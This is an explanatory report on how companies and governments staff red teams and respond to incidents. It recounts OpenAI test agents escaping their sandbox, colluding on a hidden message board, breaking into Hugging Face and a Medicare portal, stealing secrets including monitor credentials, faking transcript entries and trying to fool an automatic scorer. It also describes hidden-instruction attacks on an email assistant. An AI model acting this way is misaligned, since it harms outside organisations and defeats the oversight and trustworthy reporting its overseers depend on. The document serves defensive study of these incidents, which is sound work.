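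Fabian wants defenders to ask whether their alerts arrive in near real time, whether they can tell a hostile agent from the agents their own staff use, and whether their controls wait for a person before acting. He thinks the best preparation is for the red team to build its own attacking agent. The team can start by automating one part of a manual exercise, such as reconnaissance, and add another part in each later exercise. After a handful of exercises, a coordinating program could run the parts together as a complete attack.

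He gives no measurements to support "often", and acknowledges that there is little concrete intelligence about what real attackers are building. Google also sells security services. Agents aren't always quick, either. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took many hours. But the argument depends only on some attacks taking less time than a company's analysts take to open an alert, and a company can measure that response time this week.

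An attacking agent is also useful because the red team can run it at different speeds. If the analysts stop an attack at a human pace but not the same attack at full speed, they can detect it but respond too slowly. After the company changes its controls, the red team can repeat the same steps to see whether the change was enough. The agent still needs the same limits and supervision as in any other live exercise.

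### A timeline for the email assistant

The timings in this example are invented. The red team's agent has the password to a synthetic junior account, and its goal is to get a contract from the synthetic finance director's mailbox.

| Minute | Without an automatic response | With an automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent logs in to the junior account | The same |
| 6 | It emails a hidden instruction to the director | The same |
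| 9 | The director's assistant searches the contracts, and an alert appears | The same |
| 10 | Nothing happens | Software revokes the assistant's access to files and outgoing mail |
| 18 | The contract leaves the company | The assistant can't send the contract |
| 25 | An analyst opens the alert | An analyst opens the alert and decides whether to restore access |

Without the automatic response, the company detects the attack nine minutes before the contract leaves but still loses the contract, because the analyst opens the alert 16 minutes after it appears, seven minutes too late. Faster detection alone would hardly help. The alert would have to appear by minute 1 for the analyst to open it by minute 17, with one minute left to act. Purple teaming could easily have hidden this delay, since the analysts would have been watching for the alert.

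The software also has to revoke the right access. Locking the stolen junior account, the obvious response, would achieve nothing at minute 10, because the hidden instruction reached the director at minute 6. The company has to stop the director's assistant, even though this interrupts a senior member of staff who has done nothing wrong.

### The cost of false alarms

Most automatic responses will interrupt someone who is not under attack. Suppose the software wrongly revokes access 20 times each working day, and each mistake costs $50 in lost work and analysts' time. That comes to $250,000 over a year of 250 working days. Suppose also that without these responses, one successful theft would cost the company $2 million every four years, or $500,000 a year on average. If the automatic responses prevent 80% of that loss, they save $400,000 a year and are worth having. They would break even at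 32 false alarms a day.

The answer depends heavily on how often real attacks happen, which the company can only guess. With one theft every ten years, the same response would save $160,000 and cost $250,000. The company could then look for a cheaper response instead of giving up on automation. For example, the software could leave the assistant running and hold only its messages to unfamiliar addresses until an analyst has checked them. That would also have kept the contract inside the company at minute 18. If each false alarm then cost $5, 32 a day would cost $40,000 a year, which the company could tolerate even with one theft every ten years.

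Some drawbacks are harder to put into dollars. People whose assistants keep stopping will ask for exemptions, and directors are the most likely to get them, although their mailboxes are among the most valuable to an attacker. An attacker could also set off the response on purpose to disrupt the company during a busy week. The ECB lists a disruptive response by uninformed defenders among the reasons to stop a secret test and bring the defenders in, but software that responds within a minute may act before anyone in the control group can do that.

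The company should therefore run the software for a month without letting it revoke anything, and count how often it would have. If the number is tolerable, the red team can test the response on the synthetic accounts before the company turns it on for real employees.

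## Calling on the teams during a real incident

At some point, a real attack will trigger an alert about the email assistant. The red teams then stop their simulated attacks and help the defenders remove the intruder. In this second kind of backup, the teams serve as a reserve for when the defences fail.

### What a red team can do for the defenders

The red team can first tell security operations whether the activity is an exercise, which should take only minutes with the activity log. Even if the log has a matching entry, somebody still has to check that the testers, or their AI agent, have stayed within the rules of engagement. If the agent has opened a real director's mailbox, for example, the company has a real incident even though the activity began as an exercise.

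The teams next trace the intruder's path. The analysts may know only that the director's AI assistant sent a contract at 02:14. The AI red team looks at what the assistant read just before that and finds the hidden instruction. It then tries the instruction on an isolated copy of the assistant, because the explanation is a guess until someone has reproduced the attack there. The security red team works backwards from the account that sent the email.

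The same weakness may exist elsewhere. The intruder may have sent 500 emails, of which only one has worked so far, so the red team searches other mailboxes for the same instruction. It also checks other products that read outside material, such as an assistant that summarises customer complaints. A small team should usually do both before writing a full history of the attack, because they can prevent further losses that night.

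Before the assistant goes back into service, the red team tries to break the fix, as it would after an exercise, and looks for other ways to extract a contract.

### Who takes command and which exercises stop

One person in security operations should command the response, and both red teams should take orders from that person until the incident is over. The head of a red team may understand the attack better, but is less likely to know which services the company can't do without. A red team that investigates on its own will also leave traces that look like the intruder's.

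The commander needs the authority to switch off the assistant for the whole company without first reaching the head of the product. The AI red team can advise on what switching it off would do, such as whether the assistant will still finish tasks it has already started.

The commander should stop these exercises at once:

- any that touch the affected system, or anything that shares a server or login system with it
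- any that raise alerts for the same analysts
- any that use an attacking agent, until someone has shown that the agent isn't part of the incident

A test on a closed copy can continue if the copy shares nothing with the affected system and the responders don't need the testers. The red teams give the commander a list of every account, address and program they have left in place, then disable them all. Otherwise, analysts may spend hours investigating what an earlier exercise left behind.

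Responders also need a way to communicate that the intruder can't monitor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained working keys to its staff messaging platform, according to OpenAI.

Somebody from each red team has to be reachable at night. If the nine people in the earlier staffing estimate rotate weekly, each is on call almost six weeks a year. In a team of four, each is on call 13 weeks a year, which is a lot to ask of people who were hired to run planned exercises.

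### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an AI system can exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly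 persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
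|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over the package server and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
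| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with software that uses a language model to pick out real signals from routine security alerts. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about agents attacking its own systems, and its responders did not at first see a connection to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

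The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Tracing suspicious activity to the company's own test shows only who started it. Responders also need to check whether the test allows that activity, and stop the test if it doesn't.

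Defenders also can't tell a real intruder from a good red team by how it behaves, since both may act cautiously and avoid causing damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face reported that it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. A person reading one action per minute would need more than seven working weeks to read them all.

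While pushing the agents out, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. They matched these logs with records from Hugging Face's servers to connect commands with their effects. AI models then helped them build the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

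The staff first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble even inside OpenAI, until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

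Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an incident. A red team can help with the vetting because its activity log shows what happened in the last exercise. The test is to give the model the defenders' records from that exercise, ask it to reconstruct the attack, and compare its answer with the log. This shows which records the model refuses to read, which parts of the attack it misses, and which details it invents.

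Such checks are necessary. One of the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used for their analysis missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A model that reads the email assistant's records might also obey the hidden instruction in them, so the model should have no way to send or change anything.

Hugging Face's records showed what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, which has to close the same security holes either way. It matters more to OpenAI, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would not stop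 agents from looking for the scorer.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI's first repair shows why someone should try to break a fix before systems reopen. After OpenAI found the takeover on 5 July, it rebuilt the package server, stopped giving new tests a shared credential, and blocked the routes that the agents had used. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

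This time they exploited a different flaw that nobody had known about. A tester who only repeated the old attack would have declared the repair a success. A better test would have given an agent the goal of reaching the internet by any route, with someone ready to cut the connection. OpenAI does not mention such a test in its account of the repair. A red team might have run one and still missed the flaw.

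The clean-up was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

The reports do not show that a standing red team changed the outcome at either company, though one may have helped without anyone recording it. Hugging Face mentions no red team in its disclosure. OpenAI's report mentions red teams only in the lessons and planned changes, where the company says that its existing red-team processes are carrying out initial assessments and that it wants more continuous attacks by AI agents. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether a red team helped at OpenAI, because the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and response was outside the scope of their work.

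### When the company's own test caused the incident

If the AI red team's attacking agent sends a real contract to a stranger, the team has to help stop the agent, since nobody else knows it as well. The team should then hand over its logs and answer questions, but it should not decide what went wrong, because it might have to conclude that its own members wrote a careless prompt or ignored a stop condition. The security red team could investigate if it took no part in the exercise. If both teams took part, or if they share a manager, the company should use internal audit or somebody from outside.

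OpenAI had this conflict on a much larger scale. It trained the models, set up the tests, ran the servers and then led the investigation. It also faced possible legal trouble. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Bruce Schneier asked why the United States wasn't prosecuting OpenAI for computer crime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

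OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. It says CrowdStrike was one of the experts who were hired to help its outside lawyers. Those lawyers have a legitimate duty to protect OpenAI, but that is a different job from establishing what OpenAI did wrong.

Wijk and colleagues were more independent. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days on the company's premises. OpenAI defined the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, but they could say in the report whether the company had removed anything important.

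They got more access because they kept asking. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. They significantly expanded and revised their report as they learned more. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have relied on a small selection made by the company under investigation.

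The investigators still had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had faked some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of them. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing fakes would have been harder to find.

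Wijk and colleagues also say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a company would learn more from an investigator who didn't need to be invited back.

The agreed scope did not cover why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is the question that matters most to anyone who runs a response team. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes, and that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the same report shows the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

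According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like this systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigations. Containment is best left to the company's own staff, because an attack has to be stopped at once and outsiders need time to learn the systems. The investigation can start as soon as the staff have preserved the records.

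Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Outsiders may see material that would help an attacker or a competitor, so companies insist on the right to redact, which can leave readers with little to check. For instance, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

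A company can settle much of this in a contract before an incident. The contract should let the investigator choose the dates and the data, interview the staff who were on call, and give the board an unredacted report. The people who ran the test may correct factual errors in the report but not edit its conclusions.

### Changes in staffing and procedure

Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That figure covers all three kinds of work, so it is not a count of new red teamers or incident responders. Engineers who have built a product can help repair it quickly, but most would need training before they could attack it well.

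On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks he would announce new steps to strengthen the company's safety and security practices. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), does not mention further staff transfers.

The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

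OpenAI's report describes new procedures but gives no staff numbers. The company is writing down who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is also extending its software for monitoring models' reasoning, and the software now alerts staff at any hour in the most severe cases. OpenAI says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made that claim after studying the attack, and an alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

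A new rule addresses that problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging something. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

A different monitoring tool raised the 19 July alert at 12:03 UTC. If the same rule had applied, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03. Instead, they began stopping them at 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

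## How governments set up their own teams

When a tax office gives its staff an AI email assistant, its managers can authorise a test attack on the office's own accounts and network, but they need the developer's cooperation or a law to test the underlying model. If an intruder gets into taxpayers' files, the office may need help from a national agency that has seen similar attacks.

The United States and the United Kingdom give these three jobs to different bodies. An official who calls the country's best-known AI testers about a break-in on the tax office's network may reach a team that evaluates AI models and has no responsibility for that network.

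### How the US military certifies its red teams

The US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has permanent cyber red teams in the military services and some of its agencies. For years, these teams had little in common. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) quotes the department's inspector general, who found that each part of the department staffed, trained and prioritised its own teams without a unified approach. In an older audit, the inspector general found that red teams wrote incomplete reports and did not always send them to the people who needed them.

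DoD (2024) addressed these gaps in Instruction 8585.01, which took effect in January 2024. It requires two approvals before a team can operate across the department's networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) first certifies the team after checking that it can imitate real adversaries with minimal risk. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, then accredits it. Teams must tell Cyber Command about significant changes in personnel. This makes sense because a team that has lost most of its members may no longer have the skills that the NSA certified.

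Even with both approvals, to attack a system the team needs authorisation for each event from an official in the part of the department responsible for that system. If the team comes from a different part of the department, Cyber Command has to authorise the work explicitly.

Every team must be able to play three roles, unless the department's chief information officer grants a waiver:

| Role | What the team attacks | Who knows about it |
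|---|---|---|
| Tester | A system that the department is still buying or developing | The system's owner may know and work openly with the team |
| Assessor | A live network | Only a few "trusted agents" |
| Aggressor | Networks in a military exercise, while imitating a specific opponent | The staff who control the exercise |

The roles roughly match kinds of exercise that a company might run. The tester can work much like a red team in purple teaming, and the assessor carries out an unannounced attack. The aggressor's purpose is to train people, so it attacks at a pace that suits them. If it shut down every network in the first hour, the trainees would learn very little.

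The trusted agents do part of the job of a company's control group. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and must not reveal when an operation starts or ends, which addresses the red team is using or what it is targeting. The red teams also report their activities to the headquarters that defends the department's networks, so it can tell an exercise from a real attack.

After the test, the team reports its findings to the organisation that requested it. That organisation must write a plan for how and when it will fix the problems. A security chief in each part of the department tracks the findings and repairs, and reports them to Cyber Command, the NSA and the commanders concerned. At least as written, these rules address the complaint in the older audit.

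The organisation also has to reset its network and destroy any technical notes from the exercise that list the red team's addresses and signatures. Companies could benefit from the same rule. Defenders who keep such a list may catch the next exercise within minutes by recognising the testers, but would still miss a criminal who used the same methods from another address.

According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Marine Corps carried out a cooperative cyber assessment of an amphibious combat vehicle with a 30mm cannon in June 2024, followed by an adversarial one in May 2025. The eleven months between them left time to fix the problems found in the first. The full results go into a classified report.

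The instruction's examples of specialised technology include weapons, control systems and radio links, but not AI, so a certified team may have no one who can attack an AI model.

### Too few testers

DOT&E, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to Congress each year. It also arranges red teams for many tests and exercises, so it sees when there are too few teams.

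DOT&E has made much the same complaint for years. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted its finding that red teams were "stretched thin by high demand" and lacked the people to imitate sophisticated attackers routinely. In its report on fiscal year 2023, DOT&E asked for more red team resources because military commands wanted more realistic exercises. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its March 2026 report, DOT&E again asks for additional red teams. It also asks for full staffing of existing teams and more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio links and the use of AI in cyberattack and defence.

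DOT&E uses the department's red teams and would have an easier job if there were more of them, so its description of them as "stretched" partly reflects its own interest. It also gives no figure for the shortage. The department could provide one, because the 2024 instruction requires each part of it to report every year how many requests for a red team went unmet. That count would be more useful than the word "stretched", though it would leave out commanders who had given up asking.

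DOT&E has itself lost staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Of the 173 weapons programmes DOT&E was overseeing in May 2025, 90 (52%) came off its oversight list after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Some had been cancelled or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The military services can still send red teams against a weapon that has left the list, but DOT&E no longer checks how well they do it.

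The department has taken at least one step towards permanent careers in this work. In April 2025, according to DoD's *DCWF Readiness Bulletin*, a workforce board approved "Red Team Specialist" as a new role in the department's catalogue of cyber jobs. Recognising the role makes it easier to advertise posts and plan training, but doesn't fund the posts.

### DARPA's trial AI red team

The department's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build the AI expertise that the cyber red teams lack. Its programme is called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages it, says in DARPA's announcement that there is no well-developed capability to check AI systems already on the battlefield for weaknesses. The department wrote rules for testing AI before it had developed this capability. Its official list of manuals includes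 one on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, dated December 2024.

Researchers already know many attacks that could work, such as corrupting the data that a model learns from, stealing a copy of the model, or printing a patch that causes a vision system to misread what it sees. But DARPA points out that they have mostly tried these in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail when the patch is muddy and the camera is on a moving vehicle. It may also fool the camera without affecting the mission, because a second sensor corrects the mistake. SABER is meant to find out which attacks matter in the field.

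Bastian also wants to know how an enemy could combine attacks. For example, an enemy might use ordinary hacking to break into a drone's radio link, then use the link to feed false images to the AI model.

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the agency tells bidders that contractors from three of the contract areas together form the AI red team. Contractors in another area supply information about the ground and air vehicles and the planned exercises. The video transcript in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER* describes the goal as an exemplary team similar to the cyber red teams in industry and the Defense Department.

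SABER is a research project, so its red team is not yet a standing one. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025) says the work should enable future AI red teams across the department and the wider government. That requires a permanent organisation to take over the tools and find posts for people who can use them. To keep the contractors' knowledge, that organisation should have its own staff take part in the exercises while SABER is still running. Existing cyber red teams are an obvious choice for this role because they already have certificates, network access and reporting rules.

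### CAISI, the NSA and CISA

Outside the military, the United States divides the work among bodies with quite different powers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests companies' AI models but doesn't defend anyone's network. The Commerce Department reorganised the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and made it the main point of contact for AI companies that want the government to test their systems. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its findings go first to the developer, which can change the model, and to government officials who need to know what the model can do.

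The NSA protects the government's most sensitive systems and advises companies that supply the military. Its AI Security Center, set up in 2023, publishes advice on securing AI. The NSA also certifies the red teams that attack the Defense Department's systems to test them, which gives it influence over how they work even when its own staff take no part.

CISA helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Its red teams have staged attacks on both, with the operator's agreement when the target was infrastructure. CISA has published lessons from some of these exercises without naming the organisation. The tax office would call CISA, not CAISI, about an intruder. If the intruder had used a hidden instruction, CISA might need CAISI's knowledge of the model, so the two should agree in advance how to share it.

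### The United Kingdom and Japan

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations defend themselves.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before release, and it shares its findings with them and publishes some. This arrangement has helped AISI see models early, but a developer that dislikes the findings can stop cooperating. AISI can also cause incidents itself, as its 122 test runs with open internet access showed.

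The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It publishes advice, helps with serious incidents, and approves private companies to run penetration tests on public bodies under the CHECK scheme. This approval resembles the NSA's certification of military teams, except that the testers are commercial firms and the findings belong to the client. Government departments remain responsible for their own systems.

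The division works well for a question such as whether a model could help someone break into a bank. AISI can measure what the model does, and the NCSC can tell banks what to change. The division is less clear for the tax office's email assistant. AISI studies the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions and the NCSC deals with the stolen account, but each could leave the combined attack to the other. The tax office shouldn't have to diagnose the attack before calling for help, so one of the two agencies should take the call and bring in the other.

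Japan relies more on written guidance. Its AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024 at the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published a guide to red teaming that year for organisations that develop or provide AI systems. The guide covers planning, attacks and reporting. Organisations that follow it run the tests themselves and keep the findings. The government can therefore reach many more organisations than it has staff to test, but it learns less about what they find.

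| Body | Whom it tests | Authority | Who gets the findings | Permanent or project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military cyber red teams | Military networks and weapons | Department rules, plus permission for each event | The organisation tested, Cyber Command, the NSA and commanders | Permanent |
| SABER | AI in ground and air vehicles | Research contracts | DARPA | Project |
| CAISI | Companies' models | Mostly voluntary agreements | The developer and government officials | Standing office |
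| CISA | Civilian agencies and infrastructure operators | Its legal duties, or the operator's consent | The organisation tested | Standing agency |
| AISI (UK) | Companies' models | Voluntary access | The developer, the government and sometimes the public | Standing body |
| NCSC (UK) | Approves firms that test public bodies | Its role as national cyber authority | The firm's client | Permanent |
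| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Guides organisations that test themselves | Voluntary guidance | The organisation itself | Standing body |

A standing body lasts only as long as it has funding and political support. Voluntary agreements are even easier to end, and either side can withdraw from them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

None of these arrangements guarantees that a company will quickly tell a government when the company's AI agent has accessed a public system. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October.

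The delay has two parts, and their lengths depend on which day in August OpenAI made the discovery:

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From access to discovery | 44 to 74 |
| From discovery to notice | 10 to 40 |
| From access to notice | 84 |
| From notice to hearing | 26 |

The company needs better monitoring to shorten the first interval. It also has to search its old records after any serious incident, because one escape is a reason to suspect others. By 20 July, when it connected its tests to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had reason to suspect other escapes.

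The gap between discovery and notice was at least ten days, which is long. Anthropic notified outside organisations four days after it began searching its records in July, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what the agent had done in the portal. But a company can say in its first notice that the facts are uncertain, and the people who run the portal are often better placed to check them.

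The defenders' own records may not last that long, and a company that waits until it understands everything before copying them can lose evidence it needs. If a portal deletes its detailed logs after 60 days, the entries for 18 June disappear on 17 August, more than three weeks before the notice. If it keeps them for 90 days, the defenders have six days left to copy them.

A company and a government therefore need a way to reach each other before either knows much about an incident. The government needs a phone number and a secure address that someone monitors at all hours, and that person must be able to reach whoever can disable an account on the affected system. In Australia, this would involve both Services Australia, which runs Medicare's services, and the national cyber security centre. The company's head of incident response needs authority to send a notice within hours, without waiting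 for a senior executive or lawyers to agree on every word.

The first notice should be short enough to write that day:

- which system the agent reached, and the exact times
- the network addresses and accounts it used
- what it read, changed or copied, as far as the company knows
- whether the agent has stopped, and whether any password or key still works
- who at the company can answer questions that night

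Both red teams can help investigate an incident involving an AI agent. The AI red team reads the agent's transcript and separates what the agent claimed from what it did. The security red team reconstructs the route the agent took and tells the defenders which records to preserve. Neither team should decide whether to notify the government, since the incident may have started with one of their own exercises.

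Defenders also need to be able to contact the AI company first. Suppose analysts at a public agency see strange activity from a cloud provider's address at 03:00 and suspect an AI agent. They should be able to give the AI company the address and time and find out whether the agent is one of its own. The company can search its logs for traffic to the agency without revealing what its customers were doing, and stop the agent if it finds a match. The agency should treat the activity as a real attack from the start, and keep doing so if the company finds no match.

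Both sides should check that a message is authentic, because a criminal could pose as an AI company and ask an agency to "confirm" a password. Prior contact and practice make this easier. Once or twice a year, the company could send a test notice on a weekend and measure how long the notice takes to reach someone who can disable an account. If it takes two days, they have found the problem before a real incident puts medical records at risk.

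Parliament held its hearing 110 days after the access. Members can use a hearing to ask why the notice took so long and whether the law should set a deadline, but by then it is too late to protect the portal.

### One central team or one in each agency

Governments also have to decide where to place their red teamers. The best argument for a central team is that few people can do the work. If 12 agencies each need three AI red team operations a year, and each operation takes 15 person-weeks including retests, as estimated earlier, the total is 540 person-weeks. At 40 usable weeks per person, a central team needs 14 people. If each agency has its own minimum team of four, the government needs 48 people, and each team is busy for little more than a quarter of its time.

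A central team has to learn each agency's systems. If three testers spend an extra week on this in every operation, the total rises to 648 person-weeks and the team needs 17 people, still far fewer than 48. A tax office or defence ministry might need the ten or so operations a year that justify a local team, but a small regulator almost certainly wouldn't.

The central team's weakness is that agencies have to wait their turn for a test. A serious incident that occupies six people for eight weeks takes 48 person-weeks, enough time for about three operations. Small agencies will probably be the ones that lose their tests, and they also have the weakest defences of their own. Someone outside the team should set the order of work, and the team should publish at least the number of requests it turned down.

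Some attacks require more knowledge of how an agency works than others. A central tester can write a hidden instruction without knowing much about tax, but someone in the tax office knows that a clerk can approve a refund below a certain amount without a second signature, and that the AI assistant can prepare the form. An attacker who learns this could try to get a fraudulent refund without stealing any files. The central team should therefore borrow an employee from each agency it tests, provided that person doesn't warn the defenders.

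The need for secrecy can justify either a central team or separate ones. With a central team, fewer people need security clearance and access to the attack tools. But the team also holds a record of every agency's unrepaired weaknesses, which makes it a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. Separate teams limit what one theft can reveal, but make it harder for agencies to learn from each other. If one agency classifies a flaw it found in an email assistant, another may install the same assistant, with the same flaw, a month later. Agencies usually compromise by keeping the target and the exact attack secret while sharing the type of weakness and how to repair it.

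A central team is also more independent of the agency it tests, because the agency's head can't cut its budget or rewrite its report, but the team still depends on others in government. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 partly to report to lawmakers, but that didn't protect its staff or its oversight list. A central body that both advises agencies and attacks them also has a conflict of interest, because an attack may show that its advice was poor.

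The military's certification system has some of the same difficulty. DoD makes the NSA's director responsible both for the NSA's own red teams and for certifying all DoD red teams, so the NSA may be judging its own staff. Cyber Command accredits the teams separately, which is a partial check, but the same officer has usually led both organisations. An evaluator from elsewhere in the department could take part when the NSA's own team is being certified.

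It makes sense for most governments to have agencies with enough work keep their own security red teams, while a central group supplies the AI specialists and one body sets the standard for both. The teams should report every serious finding to the agency that has to fix the problem and to one office outside that agency.

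## Judging whether the teams work

A company can have skilled red teams, sensible reporting lines and frequent exercises and still be no safer, because the office that receives a serious finding can file it and do nothing. Whoever pays for the teams needs ways to notice ignored findings before an intruder exploits them.

### How red teams lose their force

*Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a flaw in the design is hard to fix, and everyone who promised a release date has a reason to play it down.

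One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into weather forecasting software through a backdoor, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might make good publicity on social media, then became furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said the defenders could not repair the flaw.

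On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Elsewhere, the whole red team was four part-time interns. A small team can still break in, but it then has to argue that the flaw is serious, and an intern is badly placed to win that argument with a senior engineer.

Working closely with developers also narrowed the range of attacks that testers tried. A university researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws in that training, where the developers have already prepared defences. In another team, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it, but nobody can know that without a regression test. The red team still needs the developers' help to understand a system, so it makes more sense to delay contact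 until the testers have looked for flaws on their own than to forbid it.

Some teams had little room for imagination. The testers of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the chatbot to produce them. A team can work through such a list every month and never test for other failures, such as an email assistant sending a contract to a stranger. A participant at an e-commerce company explained minimal testing by saying that regulators were unlikely to single out one company, so the aim was to be "the second least" compliant.

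The study can't show how common these problems are. Early participants recruited others from their own networks, more than half of the 17 participants had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. The interviews also give only one side of each dispute. The boss who wanted the blue team to win might have said the tester ignored the agreed limits. But these problems aren't unique to China or AI, and US officials had documented some of them more than twenty years earlier.

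### The aviation authority's red team

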